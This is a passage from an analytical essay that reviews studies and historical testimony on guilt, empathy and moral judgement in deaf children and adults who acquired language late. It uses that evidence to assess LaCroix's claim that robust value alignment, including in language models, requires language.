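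The study is weaker evidence about early signing. Only nine students were native signers, too few to detect any but a very large advantage. The late signers had done well enough to reach college, so the sample left out those whom late language had harmed most. The students with implants had received their first one at an average age of six years and seven months, so as a group they are a poor test of early access to speech. The results show that an early signed language does not guarantee high scores on advanced tests, but early language could still make a difference on simpler ones.

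### What the explanations would mean for LaCroix

The grammar account would support LaCroix most. His argument from the richness of language was incomplete, because people can combine gestures and single words without grammar. If children need complements to think about false beliefs, combining gestures and words is not enough. But the account covers only false beliefs. A child who lacked complements could still understand that his sister is hurt and that he should not have pushed her.

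If conversation is what matters, language may still be necessary in practice, since nobody has shown another way to discuss thoughts in as much detail. But homesigners do converse in gestures. Researchers could record whether they ever gesture to their families about someone's mistaken belief, and whether those who do are better at false-belief tasks. If they are, a full language would be useful but not necessary. Meristo and Surian also consider that conversation may only give children practice in using an ability they already have, in which case language would help them show their understanding but would not create it.

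If a lack of shared attention explained the delay, the claim that language is necessary would be weaker. Hearing parents can learn to wait for a deaf child's gaze before they know any signs. If that were enough to prevent the delay, the cause would be a lack of shared attention that occurred alongside the lack of language.

If the tests are at fault, LaCroix loses his evidence, but his critics still have no counterexample. They would need someone without a language who clearly understands a false belief, and Begby's examples don't establish that.

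Conversation is currently the best explanation for the delay. It fits the results from the Estonian schools and the way parents talked to their twins, and it can include grammar, since children learn grammar by talking. Poor tests have probably made the delay look larger or more general than it is, but they are unlikely to account for all of it, because it also appears in studies with fluent signers and very simple language. The evidence supports the view that language helps people understand beliefs, but does not establish that they need language to do so. It also leaves open whether children who miss these conversations feel less guilt or care less about others.

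## Guilt, empathy and moral judgement in deaf children

Psychologists have studied guilt, empathy and moral judgment in deaf children much less than these children's understanding of false beliefs. Most of the children in these studies have hearing parents and use hearing aids or cochlear implants, so the results concern delayed access to language, and the delay is often fairly short. On the whole, the deaf children share other people's distress about as much as hearing children do. But they show less guilt, help slightly less often and have more trouble telling a liar from someone who made an honest mistake.

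### Staged accidents and failures

*Preliminary findings on associations between moral emotions and social behavior* (Ketelaar, Wiefferink and colleagues, 2015), the most detailed study of guilt, tested children too young to answer questions about it. It compared 60 children with cochlear implants with 184 hearing children, all aged 14 to 61 months and all with hearing parents. The deaf children had received their first implant at 16 months on average, and 38 of them preferred some form of signing, mostly spoken Dutch with supporting signs.

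Each child went through three small mishaps. The wheels came off the experimenter's toy car while the child was playing with it. The child copied a drawing, and the experimenter reacted negatively however good the copy was. Then the experimenter easily opened and closed a bottle with a childproof cap and handed it to the child, who could not open it. The researchers scored how much the child reacted negatively, turned away, slumped and pouted. Afterward, the experimenter praised a second drawing and secretly released the cap so that the child could open the bottle. This time the researchers looked for signs of pride, such as smiling and standing up straight.

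| Measure | Scale | Children with implants | Hearing children | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shame and guilt | 0 to 2 | 0.19 | 0.41 | Yes |
| Pride | 0 to 2 | 0.70 | 0.89 | Yes |
| Emotion words known | 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.57 | Yes |
| Cooperation | 0 to 2 | 1.62 | 1.62 | No |
| Social competence | 0 to 2 | 1.42 | 1.48 | No |
| Behavior problems | 0 to 2 | 0.61 | 0.53 | No |

The gap in shame and guilt between the two groups is large compared with how much the children varied, though both groups scored near the bottom of the scale. Shame and guilt increased with age in both groups, so the children with implants may develop these emotions later rather than never. Yet the children with implants behaved as well as the hearing children, as rated by experimenters and parents. Experimenters rated cooperation, based on how motivated the children were and how readily they followed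 instructions, and parents rated social competence and behavior problems.

Ketelaar and colleagues suggest that the deaf children had learned how to behave without learning to judge themselves. A parent who says "do not hit your brother" corrects the behavior but doesn't explain what is wrong with it. Hearing children can pick up the explanation from other conversations, which deaf children often miss. If this is right, delayed language slows the internalizing of values without affecting outward behavior. That would be important evidence for LaCroix, but the study supports it only weakly.

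### Conscience or sensitivity to disapproval

Two of the three mishaps involved failing at a task, which wrongs nobody. The third, breaking the car, resembled wrongdoing but was an accident. The scoring also favored shame over guilt. Ketelaar and colleagues explain that shame makes people hide or look away, while guilt makes them apologize or try to repair the damage. But their score combined the two emotions and counted neither apologies nor attempts at repair. A child with a strong conscience who calmly tried to put the wheels back on would have scored zero.

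The children with implants might also have missed the experimenter's disapproval, because some earlier studies found that children with implants are worse at reading faces and tones of voice. They did not need to hear the disapproval, since the tasks relied on gestures and the experimenters were fluent signers who used each child's preferred way of communicating, but they did need to recognize it. If this explains the gap, the gap should be widest in the drawing task, where the experimenter always criticized the result. The published score can't be used to check this because it averages all three tasks.

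The results for pride also suggest that the cause is broader than conscience. A weak conscience would not explain why a child showed less pride in opening a bottle. She would show less pride and less shame if she paid less attention to what an adult thought of her performance, or if she expressed her feelings less.

Language skills did not predict shame and guilt among the children with implants. The correlations with understanding speech, producing words and producing sentences were all between –0.11 and –0.02. This is only weak evidence against the idea that better language makes children feel guiltier, because only 43 children had language scores, and a sample of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about half the time. The tests also measured spoken Dutch, so they would underrate a child who signed well. The results for emotion words are more informative because parents counted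 both spoken and signed words. Knowing more of these words was not associated with showing more shame and guilt, either among the children with implants or among the 184 hearing children.

Parenting could explain the gap without any direct effect of language. Ketelaar and colleagues cite a study in which fathers of deaf children were more protective and less strict than other fathers. Children who are seldom scolded may feel less guilty, and lenient parents may also describe their children's behavior too favorably. But leniency at home would not explain the equal cooperation scores, because the experimenters assigned those scores.

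### Sharing distress and offering help

Empathy is a better test of the view that moral concern comes before language, since a child can be upset by someone's crying without judging anyone. *The Developmental Trajectory of Empathy and Its Association with Early Symptoms* (Tsou, Li and colleagues, 2021) covers 71 children with implants and 272 hearing children, who were between one and five at the start. Their parents filled in the same questionnaire up to four times, about a year apart. They reported, for example, whether their child got upset when another child cried and whether their child tried to comfort the other one.

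The two groups were equally likely to become distressed when other children were, and to recognize their parents' emotions. The children with implants comforted and helped others a little less, by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 12. Tsou and colleagues cite a study by Dirks and others that also found that children shared others' feelings equally but helped less often. Many families dropped out, and 27 of the children with implants and 68 of the hearing children remained at the end.

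The pattern also appears in China. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy Development in Preschoolers With/Without Hearing Loss*, studied 129 deaf or hard-of-hearing children and 121 hearing children in Beijing, at a center that teaches deaf children mainly through speech. Parents again reported that the deaf children shared distress as much as the hearing children did but helped less. The difference in helping was tiny, however. On a scale from 0 to 2, the deaf children averaged 0.90 and the hearing children 0.96 the first time, and 1.10 and 1.13 about a year later.

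Parents may not notice everything their children do, and parents of deaf children may have different expectations. Netten, Rieffe and colleagues (2015), in *Low Empathy in Deaf and Hard of Hearing (Pre)Adolescents*, avoided these problems by watching how 9- to 16-year-olds reacted to an experimenter. She told them happily that a friend had invited her to the movies, and half an hour later she said sadly that the friend had canceled. She also searched for a pen that the child could see behind a binder, and dropped something on the floor and said "oops". The study included 122 children with hearing aids or implants and 162 hearing children.

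The deaf children paid more attention to the experimenter's emotions, averaging 2.5 out of 3 compared with 2.2. But they were less supportive, scoring 2.6 compared with 2.9. Both differences remained after the researchers adjusted for language skills and intelligence. The difference in attention may have little to do with empathy, because looking at the experimenter counted as attention and deaf children often need to watch people's faces to follow what they are saying.

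Netten and colleagues think deaf children help less because they have had fewer chances to learn from other people's interactions. A girl who sees and hears her mother comfort her brother over a lost football learns why he is sad and how to comfort him. Missing such moments could explain why a child does not know how to console a disappointed adult, but it does not explain well why a child would fail to hand someone a pen, which many toddlers manage. Li and colleagues mention another possibility, that deaf children may not feel empowered to act. An eleven-year-old who often misunderstands hearing adults might well hesitate to interrupt one.

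Netten and colleagues did not find that children who got their implants later showed less empathy, which would be expected if late access to sound reduced it. But most of the children in their study had gained access to sound late by current standards, at an average of three years and eight months for those with implants, so the result is weak evidence about children who get an implant in their first year.

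The results on helping favor the view that rivals LaCroix's. Language delays of a year or more seem to leave children's concern for others largely intact, and the differences in helping are small enough that confidence, parents' expectations or scoring methods could explain them. But all of the children had some language, so the results cannot show how much concern a child would have without any. The results also come mainly from one network of researchers. Carolien Rieffe of Leiden University coauthored all four of these studies and the study of guilt, and her group designed several of the questionnaires.

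### Guilt and aggression in adolescence

Older children can report their own guilt, so researchers don't have to infer it from signs such as slumped shoulders. In *The Roles of Shame and Guilt in the Development of Aggression*, Broekhof, Bos and Rieffe (2021) questioned 80 deaf or hard-of-hearing and 227 hearing young people, aged 9 to 16 at the start, three times over about a year and a half. Participants rated how guilty they would feel in situations such as quickly eating the last biscuit in the tin, so that a friend got none.

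Children with hearing loss reported less shame and guilt than hearing children. At age nine, the gap in guilt was about 2.5 points on a scale from 6 to 18, and it narrowed as they got older. The two groups scored almost identically on language tests, so poor language at the time of the study cannot explain the gap. Broekhof and colleagues attribute the gap to less access to the social world, where children learn how others judge behavior. An early language delay that the children had since made up could also have contributed.

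These questions measure whether someone knows a value more than whether they have internalized it. A boy who knows that people are supposed to feel bad about taking the last biscuit can say he would feel very guilty even if he wouldn't. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences in how well the participants knew the expected answer.

The study did link guilt to behavior. Participants also reported how often they had hit, kicked or insulted someone without provocation, for example because they enjoyed it or wanted to be the boss. Such aggression was rare, though somewhat more common among those with hearing loss. In both groups, young people who felt more guilt tended to become less aggressive in this way over time, which suggests that the guilt ratings measure more than good manners. But participants rated both their own guilt and their own aggression, so someone who wanted to look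 good could have exaggerated the guilt and played down the aggression.

Other research suggests that communication matters more than deafness. *The Interplay Between Theory of Mind and Social Emotional Functioning in Adolescents* describes a study in which deaf adolescents scored higher than hearing ones for aggression, theft and deceit, and rule-breaking. But it reports that deaf children with good language skills, signed or spoken, do not have much more emotional and social difficulty than hearing children. According to the review, no known study had tested, as of 2019, whether trouble understanding other people's minds contributes to such problems in deaf adolescents.

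### Blame for honest mistakes

A child who has trouble understanding what other people believe could blame the wrong person, even if she cares about the victim as much as anyone. Kelly, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *The Understanding of Communicative Intentions in Children with Severe-to-Profound Hearing Loss*, tested this with three teddy bears and a slice of moldy bread. Tom watched the experimenter cover the mold with jam, while Ben had his back turned and was reading a book with headphones on. The third bear, who was hungry, then asked whether the bread was all right to eat, and both said it was. The children had to say whether each bear had lied or made a mistake, whether either was naughty, and why.

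The main deaf group was 26 children, aged nine and a half on average, who had hearing parents and were learning to speak English. Their vocabulary was typical of hearing six-year-olds. They averaged 2.15 points out of 4, while every hearing child of the same age scored 4. Ten native signers, tested in BSL, scored the same as hearing children their age, but most were over seven, and the test may have been too easy to reveal a small delay.

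The deaf children who were learning speech did not differ significantly from younger hearing children with the same vocabulary, who averaged 2.77. Kelly and colleagues see vocabulary as a rough measure of how much conversation a child has had, and think missed conversations explain the delay. The children might instead have had trouble with the words "lie" and "mistake". That is less likely to be the whole explanation, because they also did poorly when the question used "naughty", a word British adults use much more often with children.

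Suppose the hungry bear eats the bread and gets sick. A child who feels sorry for him may want to know whose fault it is. Tom and Ben said the same thing, with the same result, and differed only in what they knew. A child who ignores this difference will blame both or neither. Her sympathy for the sick bear may be normal, and could even make her angrier with Ben. In real life, she might see her brother go unpunished for an honest mistake and conclude that her parents don't mind what he did, or that they are unfair to her.

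However, when Kelly and colleagues asked directly, all but one of the deaf children tested knew that Ben was unaware of the mold. Many of them did not take the next step of concluding that someone who did not know the truth wasn't lying and deserves less blame. This step is partly a moral rule about excuses, which children may learn from hearing people argue over who should have known what. The rule also has exceptions. Some children called Ben naughty because he had not been looking. The researchers counted this as wrong, but adults also blame people for not paying attention.

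An older study, *Sociomoral Reasoning in Congenitally deaf children as a function of cognitive maturity*, found no delay in judgments about accidents. It compared 70 deaf children aged 7 to 13 with hearing children of similar age and background. Both groups judged pairs of stories about clumsiness, stealing and justice, a method from the psychologist Jean Piaget. In his best-known pair, one boy accidentally breaks fifteen cups by opening a door, and another breaks a single cup while sneaking some jam. Young children tend to think the first boy is naughtier, while older ones consider each boy's intentions.

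The deaf children were behind the hearing children on Piaget's tests of logical thinking, but their moral reasoning was about as mature. The study suggests that deaf children may compensate by relying more on what they see and on emotional cues. That would also help reconcile this result with the one about the bears. A boy who sneaks jam shows what he wants by what he does, whereas Tom and Ben behaved identically when they answered the hungry bear. Perhaps late language makes it harder to judge people by what they believed, but not by what they were visibly trying to do. This is only a guess, because the two studies differ in so many other ways.

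Kusché and Greenberg (1983), in *Evaluative understanding and role-taking ability*, found nearly the opposite of what the explanation from beliefs would predict. They showed 30 deaf and 30 hearing children, aged about four, six and ten, sets of four pictures that could include a good or a bad action. The children also played a hiding and guessing game that required some thought about what the other player would do. The deaf children were late to understand "good" and "bad", but by six they were no longer behind at the game. Kusché and Greenberg conclude that deaf children of school age can take another person's perspective and are delayed mainly in evaluating actions.

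If that is right, language matters for knowing values in a way that has little to do with theory of mind. A child playing a hiding game could understand that the other player expects the coin to be in the left hand, and still not have learned which actions her community condemns. But children may be able to play hiding games, like other games of deception, without thinking about beliefs. And a child who is late to understand the words "good" and "bad" could seem late to understand the difference between kindness and cruelty.

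### Moral dilemmas and the language to discuss them

Interviews about moral dilemmas depend even more on language. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg asked people, for example, whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and scored their reasons rather than their answers. At Stage 1, people appeal to avoiding punishment; at Stage 2, to self-interest or exchanging favors; at Stage 3, to relationships and being a good person; and at Stage 4, to law and social order.

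*The Structure of Moral Reasoning in Hearing-Impaired Students* (1988) tested 15 deaf pupils aged 12 to 15 on four simplified moral dilemmas. The pupils read each dilemma and then watched it in ASL. *The structure of moral reasoning in hearing impaired students* (Sam, 1984), a thesis that appears to describe the same study, adds that pupils could answer in whichever way they preferred to communicate. They reasoned at Kohlberg's Stages 1 and 2, whereas his norms put hearing pupils of that age at Stages 2, 3 and 4. Pupils who read better tended to reason at a higher level, with a correlation of 0.62.

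The study concludes that moral reasoning is related to language development. That is probably true of the scores, but it may not be true of the pupils' moral understanding. A girl who says only "he'll go to jail" will get a Stage 1 score, even if she also thinks the man would betray his wife by letting her die but cannot put it into words. Better language would raise her score without changing her values. The correlation fits this explanation as well as it fits the idea that language improves moral thinking. With 15 pupils, its true size could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.86. Reading is also a test of written English, which a fluent signer may not know well. No hearing pupils took the simplified version, so the comparison with Kohlberg's norms is rough.

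In *Grant proposal for a study on moral development of deaf children*, Marchut (2005) planned to examine biases in Kohlberg's theory and methods and to compare five groups of children. Three groups were deaf children with either deaf parents who signed fluently, hearing parents at least one of whom signed fluently, or hearing parents who did not sign. The other two were hearing children with either deaf or hearing parents. This comparison would be a good way to separate the effects of language at home from those of deafness and of having deaf parents, but the proposal contains no results.

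Even a perfectly fair interview would leave open whether people live by the reasons they give.

### Fairness, late signers and unwatched conduct

These studies barely address some of the most relevant questions. Research on generosity goes back at least to *Imitative altruism by deaf children* (Schwartz and Bryan, 1971), but the recent studies measured kindness by questioning parents and children or watching whether a child helped an experimenter. None of them asked deaf children to divide treats between two others, or tested whether they would object when someone took more than a fair share. The only evidence on fairness comes from judgments about stories.

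None of these studies compared native signers with late signers on guilt or empathy, and none included homesigners. The only evidence of what early signing can do for moral judgment in particular comes from the group in the moldy bread study who signed from birth. The nearest evidence about late signers comes from the Nicaraguans' retellings of the temptation cartoon and delayed ASL signers' answers to moral questions. Research on moral emotions has not included the people with the longest language delays, who could tell us most about whether values depend on language.

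The biggest gap in the evidence concerns internalization. An adult was in the room during every staged task, and the questionnaires asked about imagined situations or relied on people's reports. The equal scores for cooperation show only that deaf children follow instructions while the person giving them is watching. Records of theft are better evidence of what people do alone, because people usually steal in private, but the records include only discovered thefts.

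Researchers could study this without speech. For example, an experimenter could show a child by gesture that a toy belongs to another child, who would be upset to lose it, and then leave the room while a camera records. The study could include native signers and late signers of the same age, and a version for adults could include homesigners. A child might leave the toy alone only because she suspects that someone will check. The evidence would be stronger if she also protected something new, such as another child's drawing left out in the rain, when nobody had shown her what to do and she had no reason to expect anyone to find out.

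## Moral life before language in testimony and case histories

Deaf people who first learned a full language at eleven or fifteen can later describe how they understood right and wrong before then. American schools for the deaf were already collecting pupils' recollections in the 1830s, and a few individuals have left more detailed histories. These cases come much closer to testing LaCroix's claim than the studies of guilt and helping in children, who all had some language. But memories can change during years of schooling, and most of the teachers who collected these recollections were asking about religion.

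### The teachers' dispute

Collins Stone, a clergyman who later ran the American Asylum, a school for the deaf in Hartford, Connecticut, took the most pessimistic view. In *On The Religious State, And Instruction Of The Deaf And Dumb* (1848), he wrote that a deaf child who dies without schooling dies in "utter moral darkness", even in a Christian country. He lists God, the soul, a future life and divine retribution as unknown to the child, but not the difference between right and wrong, even though "moral darkness" seems to mean that the child cannot tell them apart. He also grants that the child may have the same natural character as anyone else.

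His evidence came from intelligent deaf people, both current and former pupils of the Asylum, who answered detailed questions about what they had known before they went there. He printed one reply to each question, chosen mostly for being short. One person recalled having been ignorant of "the Saviour of sinners", with a mind "without light, like an idiot". Nobody could have learned that phrase before going to school, so the writer was judging an earlier self by a creed learned since. The reply is therefore good evidence that the child did not know about God, but poor evidence about whether the child minded hurting a sister.

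Harvey Peet, president of the New York Institution for the Instruction of the Deaf and Dumb, agreed with Stone about religion. In *Notions of the Deaf and Dumb Before Instruction* (1855), he wrote that he knew of no deaf person who had arrived at a correct idea of God unaided. But he thought that unschooled deaf people had a moral sense, including a sense of right and wrong about property. He called this moral sense "weak and dim" where no belief in an all-knowing God supported it.

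Peet was more confident about people who sign. He argued that a developed language of gestures is enough for moral and intellectual growth, and he knew people with little or no English who were much more morally developed than the average illiterate speaker. By a developed language he meant the kind that soon arises where a number of deaf people live together, which linguists would now call a signed language. He was therefore arguing that morality doesn't need speech, which LaCroix could accept. Peet was much less hopeful about people who had only the gestures of a hearing household. He blamed their ignorance on relatives who were too dull, stiff or lazy to help them develop something better.

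Some of Peet's opponents held a cruder, earlier version of LaCroix's claim. The Abbé Montaigne maintained that moral ideas require words, and concluded that uninstructed deaf people should receive only the sacraments the Church ordinarily gives to infants. According to Peet, some Italians opposed teaching deaf people, reasoning that a person who is not morally accountable cannot sin and is sure of salvation. Peet thought that teachers who ranked unschooled deaf people with animals either had not investigated or had generalized from people everyone had neglected.

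Schools also had reasons to describe their pupils' earlier state in dark terms. Thomas Gallaudet, who founded American deaf education, had trained as a minister during a missionary revival, according to the introduction to his *Sermon, On The Duties And Advantages Of Affording Instruction*. Peet compared the teacher of a new class to a missionary among heathens. Money was also at stake. In *Anecdotes & Incidents of the Deaf and Dumb*, Roe describes a meeting where a speaker pointed out a deaf boy who had once run barefoot with the worst boys in the streets and was now completely changed.

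Peet's aims make his remark about a moral sense more believable. He was arguing that schools should teach religion within weeks of a pupil's arrival, because he thought a houseful of children needed the fear of an all-seeing God to keep them in order. A strong natural conscience would have weakened his case, so he had little reason to invent one. It is less clear how he knew about it, since the recollections he printed are about something else.

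### Recollections of being good and bad

Peet questioned pupils in the three most advanced classes at his school. Most had started there at eleven or twelve, or earlier. The questions he reports were about God, the creation of the world, the soul, death, churchgoing and the heavens, and none were about stealing, lying or cruelty. The pupils therefore wrote about good and bad conduct in passing, but without being asked to.

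One boy's brother had told him in gestures about a being who burned the corpses of the wicked in a hollow place and took the good into the sky. The boy remembered being torn between fear of this being and "determination to be good". Another pupil had thought of death as a punishment for bad people. A pupil at Hartford had vaguely imagined someone in the moon who watched everybody and would imprison for life anyone who was angry or bad. Before they had a full language, these children evidently knew that people approve of some conduct and condemn other conduct. It is impossible to say whether they cared for any reason except the punishment.

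There are also traces of concern for others. Jean Massieu, a French pupil who became well known, recalled that as a child he had knelt, joined his hands and moved his lips in imitation of people praying. He hoped that the sky would come down at night, make his vegetables grow and heal the sick. When his parents stayed ill, he threatened the sky with angry gestures. One of Peet's pupils, by contrast, remembered feeling no sympathy when people or animals died, and had supposed that they died from taking something harmful. This may reflect a factual mistake, which a short conversation could have corrected, more than a lack of feeling.

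Peet warned that later ideas might have colored his pupils' memories, and he knew of a teacher whose account had also changed. In 1845 Samuel Gridley Howe reported that Laura Bridgman, his deaf and blind pupil, had conceived of God by herself. But two years earlier, Peet noted, Howe had written that her questions came from words such as "God" and "Soul" that other people had carelessly mentioned. She had spent years conversing with the blind girls at her school. Such hints are just as hard to rule out in a memory of conscience. A man may sincerely remember always knowing that stealing was wrong, when he actually worked it out at school and later applied it to his childhood.

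### What gestures at home could teach

The children in these accounts did have some communication. Peet wrote that crude home gestures generally serve only to recall ideas both people already have, and that conveying a new idea takes a better-developed language and someone skilled in using it.

One mother's attempt to explain God to her child shows the difference. Sitting by the stove one winter Sunday, she pointed to the stove, then sat in an armchair, touched it and pointed upward. The child concluded that God was made of iron and sat enthroned above the sky. But the child also gathered that God would be extremely angry at bad behavior, having seen angry adults and needing only to imagine a bigger one.

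Parents could therefore teach some values long before they could explain them. *Disability and Medicine* includes an old description of deaf children whose moral instruction before schooling consisted of "mere tokens of approval or displeasure". Such tokens can teach more than "mere" suggests. If a girl takes an apple from the neighbor's tree and sees her mother's displeasure, her mother can point to the tree the next day and frown, and both will know what she means. A rule about returning a borrowed goat to a dead man's daughter may be harder to teach this way, because there may be no shared memory to point to. Peet's observation supports LaCroix somewhat on complicated values but hardly at all on theft or violence. Gestures could spread bad values too, since Peet mentions new pupils whose vicious companions had deliberately corrupted their moral feelings.

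This makes the old recollections unsuitable for deciding whether conscience is inborn, since a child who has seen ten years of frowns could have learned right and wrong from them. The recollections are still a fair test of whether conscience requires language. The question of an inborn conscience interested readers well beyond the schools, and *Popular Science Monthly* ran an article titled *Is Conscience Primitive?* in 1879.

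Deaf children could take part in worship without understanding it. Many of Peet's pupils had sat through church services with no idea of their purpose. One had thought the congregation was worshipping the clergyman, and another had taken family prayers for a kind of play. They would have looked devout to anyone watching. Peet warned that deaf people imitate those around them so well that observers find it hard to believe their motives might differ. The same caution applies to honesty, because a child who never touches the neighbor's apples may only be copying her brothers.

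### The thefts of Theophilus d'Estrella

Memories of misconduct are more useful here, because a child who steals in secret is not copying the family's public manners. The best-known case is Theophilus d'Estrella, who was born deaf in San Francisco. The biographical entry *d'Estrella, Theophilus Hope* lists him as the first student at the California School for the Deaf, on May 1, 1860, and the first deaf student at the University of California, Berkeley. He later taught at his old school. The philosopher and psychologist William James published d'Estrella's recollections in *Thought Before Language* (1892).

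As a boy, before he had a full language, d'Estrella stole small sums of money and felt no remorse. Then he took more than he had intended, felt ashamed, and stopped stealing.

If the story is accurate, it describes something very like internalizing a value. The early thefts fit LaCroix's view, since the boy either did not know that people minded or did not care. But he changed before he had a language. By d'Estrella's account, the size of the theft changed him, and no one had to explain to him what was wrong with it, so he must already have distinguished a trifle from a serious wrong.

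However, a shopkeeper is more likely to notice the loss of a large sum than a small one, so he might have been frightened and remembered the fright as shame. The two feelings are easy to confuse even at the time. He was also recalling his childhood more than thirty years after he started school, as an educated man and a teacher. Stories of young sinners who go too far and then reform were common, and they could have shaped his memories. But people who tidy up their past usually leave out the thefts they did not regret, and he admitted to those.

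He had also grown up with some communication. The people around him could show anger, and he had probably seen what happened to thieves. The case suggests that frowns, gestures and watching other people may be enough for a conscience to develop, and an opponent of LaCroix needs to show only that much. It doesn't show that a conscience can develop in someone whom nobody has ever corrected.

### Two cases in court

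Courts sometimes had to judge a deaf person's moral understanding before any schooling could change it. Jacobsen (2005) describes Luther Carey, an eight-year-old with no training in any standard signed language. One evening in February 1883, he ran into his family's restaurant and saloon near Silver City, New Mexico, shouting for his mother. He used a broom handle to act out blows to his head and a shooting, and he pretended to cut his own throat. Then he pointed to a neighbor, Abel Durán.

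In court, his mother interpreted for him. The judge wanted her to ask him what would be done to him if he lied as a witness. She made several signs and gestures, then said she could not make him understand. She said he had the murder fixed in his mind and wanted to tell about it.

Luther fetched an adult at once and singled out a man, so he seems to have thought that somebody should do something about Durán, though he may have been terrified rather than indignant. The judge's question was a poor way to find out because it concerned a hypothetical lie and its punishment. A broom handle can help someone act out a killing, but it can't express "if". The question required Luther to discuss honesty, which takes language, so a truthful boy could fail the test and the boy who misbehaves behind his grandmother's back could pass it.

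In *State v. Draper* (1868), the Delaware Superior Court considered whether an unschooled man, deaf from birth, was criminally responsible for killing Nathaniel Dickerson. Nobody disputed that he had done it. The killing is weak evidence about whether he knew it was wrong, because people fluent in a language also commit murder, knowing what others think of it. Signs that he had tried to hide the body or the weapon would have been better evidence that he knew, though they would not have shown that he cared whether it was wrong.

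### A man who learned his first signs at 27

The writer Susan Schaller met a deaf Mexican immigrant of 27, whom she calls Ildefonso, in a reading class. Neuroanthropology's *Life without language* quotes at length from an interview she gave decades later. Ildefonso had no signed language and did not know that sound existed. He studied people's moving mouths, apparently believing that everyone else could work out what was going on by looking at them.

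When Schaller signed to him, he copied her and seemed from his expression to be unsure whether this was what he was supposed to do. After days of this she stopped addressing him and began giving lessons to an empty chair, playing both teacher and pupil. Eventually he sat up rigid, having grasped that things have names. He pointed to one thing after another to get its sign, then put his head down on the table and sobbed.

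Before that day he had fed and housed himself by working or begging, and had dealt with people who could not talk to him. He also understood what Schaller calls macho behavior. Such behavior follows a local idea of how men should act, so this is some evidence that he had learned a value by watching. But he did not understand the immigration patrols. Schaller's explanation is that he could grasp only what he could see. Neuroanthropology objects that border police are visible when they arrest someone. But a bystander cannot see the rule behind the arrest, which depends on countries, citizenship and papers, and these are themselves matters of agreement. Peet's pupils had the same trouble with church services, where they could see everything that happened but did not understand its purpose.

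None of this shows whether Ildefonso would have returned a dropped wallet. His conduct is especially hard to interpret because he habitually copied others. Someone who survives by doing what the people around him seem to expect will look well behaved among honest people, whatever he cares about.

He might have answered the question himself, but he disliked talking about those years. When Schaller asked, he let his jaw drop, looked vacant and told her that he had been stupid. The person who answered Stone's questions more than a century earlier had described himself in nearly the same way. Both may have been repeating how other people had treated them. A person who learned language late is likely to underrate himself when asked whether he used to know right from wrong.

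### Neighbors and patients

Homesigners can be observed while they still lack a full language, so their conduct doesn't have to be reconstructed from memory. The four in Gagne and Coppola's study had hearing friends, and a person who regularly cheated or attacked people would have trouble keeping friends. Being accepted by dozens of acquaintances for years is in some ways a more demanding test of conduct than an experiment in which the participant can hand the experimenter a pen.

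The test has gaps, because neighbors know only about the wrongs they discover and may forgive a homesigner things they would not forgive anyone else. Begby's point that homesigners coordinate skilfully with other people doesn't help much, because people also coordinate to steal. Learning what neighbors trust a homesigner with would be more informative. If a shopkeeper leaves him alone with the till, or a sister leaves her baby with him for the day, they are relying on him to behave well when nobody is watching, and they have had years to learn whether he does.

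Clinicians' accounts are much grimmer. Hall, Levin and Anderson, in *Language deprivation syndrome* (2017), proposed that severe language deprivation may produce a recognizable mental disorder. Its possible features include disordered language, large gaps in general knowledge, and disturbances of thinking, mood or behavior. They based the proposal on 35 publications, many of which describe clinicians' patients, and acknowledged that very little empirical research supported it.

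Psychiatric patients are a misleading sample for studying whether values depend on language. Suppose 1,000 adults grew up without a language, and the 50 who behave violently all end up in psychiatric care while the other 950 stay at home. A psychiatrist who treats the 50 will see only violent people, although 95% of the group are not violent. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The proposal may still be right about the patients and could help them get suitable treatment.

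Violence in a patient is also weak evidence that he lacks values. A man who does not know why strangers have brought him to a locked ward, and cannot ask, may hit someone out of fear. Many patients have presumably also been through isolation or abuse. The missing general knowledge is more relevant, because it could include things other people learn by overhearing, such as what counts as consent or who owns what in a shared house. Someone who breaks a rule because he never learned it does not know the value behind it, and explaining the rule might be enough to change his behavior.

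### The best case so far

A single sound counterexample would refute the claim that language is necessary for learning values, and d'Estrella's case comes closest to being one. If he remembered his shame correctly, people can internalize a rule against stealing without a full language. But nobody recorded the episode when it happened, so his case makes the claim less believable without refuting it. LaCroix could also object that the rule is too simple to count as robust alignment, and Peet's evidence about home gestures suggests that this objection has some merit for harder rules.

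A better case is probably within reach, because some deaf people still learn a first language as teenagers or adults. Interviewers could talk to them within months of their starting to learn it, before years of schooling change how they describe themselves. They could ask about particular incidents, such as a quarrel over money or a broken tool, instead of asking whether the person used to know right from wrong. Relatives who remember the same incidents could then confirm or correct the story. Peet collected more than forty sets of answers from people who could have described such incidents, but he asked them about other subjects, such as what held up the moon.

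## Whether language models have the kind of language the argument requires

Unlike Carlos, who spent his childhood among relatives but had no language until he was 13, a language model has an enormous amount of text and no relatives. Developers first train it to predict the next word, then usually train it further to behave as they intend. LaCroix argues that robust value alignment requires language, and he thinks these systems do not have it.

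Studying children without a language can also show whether language is necessary for understanding other people, whereas studying a model trained on text can show at most whether language is sufficient. Even if such a model understood false beliefs perfectly, a child might still be able to learn about them without language.

### Form without meaning

LaCroix calls language models impressive "syntax engines". They learn which words plausibly follow which, and he agrees with researchers who argue that nobody can learn meaning from the form of words alone. He concludes that a model's output is "literally meaningless" and seems to make sense only because its readers have a language and project meaning onto it, as people did in the 1960s with ELIZA, a much simpler chatbot. Communication also depends on meanings that sender and receiver share, which he thinks a model cannot provide. The spread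 of language models therefore does not make him optimistic about alignment. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the same conclusion about their output.

The best-known argument for this view is Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 thought experiment, recounted in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025). Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus listens in and becomes so good at spotting patterns that it can send sensible-looking replies. Then one islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult. Bender and Koller say the octopus could not understand them, because it has no experience of coconuts or catapults.

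One reply is that text contains more information about the world than the octopus story suggests. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, like a position on a map, and words with related uses end up near one another. A system trained on pictures builds a similar map of visual concepts. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that a simple mathematical transformation can line up the two maps, so that a word's position matches that of the right visual concept. Text alone therefore seems to capture much of how things in the world relate to one another. But you can have an accurate street map without knowing which city it shows, so a defender of the octopus argument can say that the link to actual coconuts is still missing.

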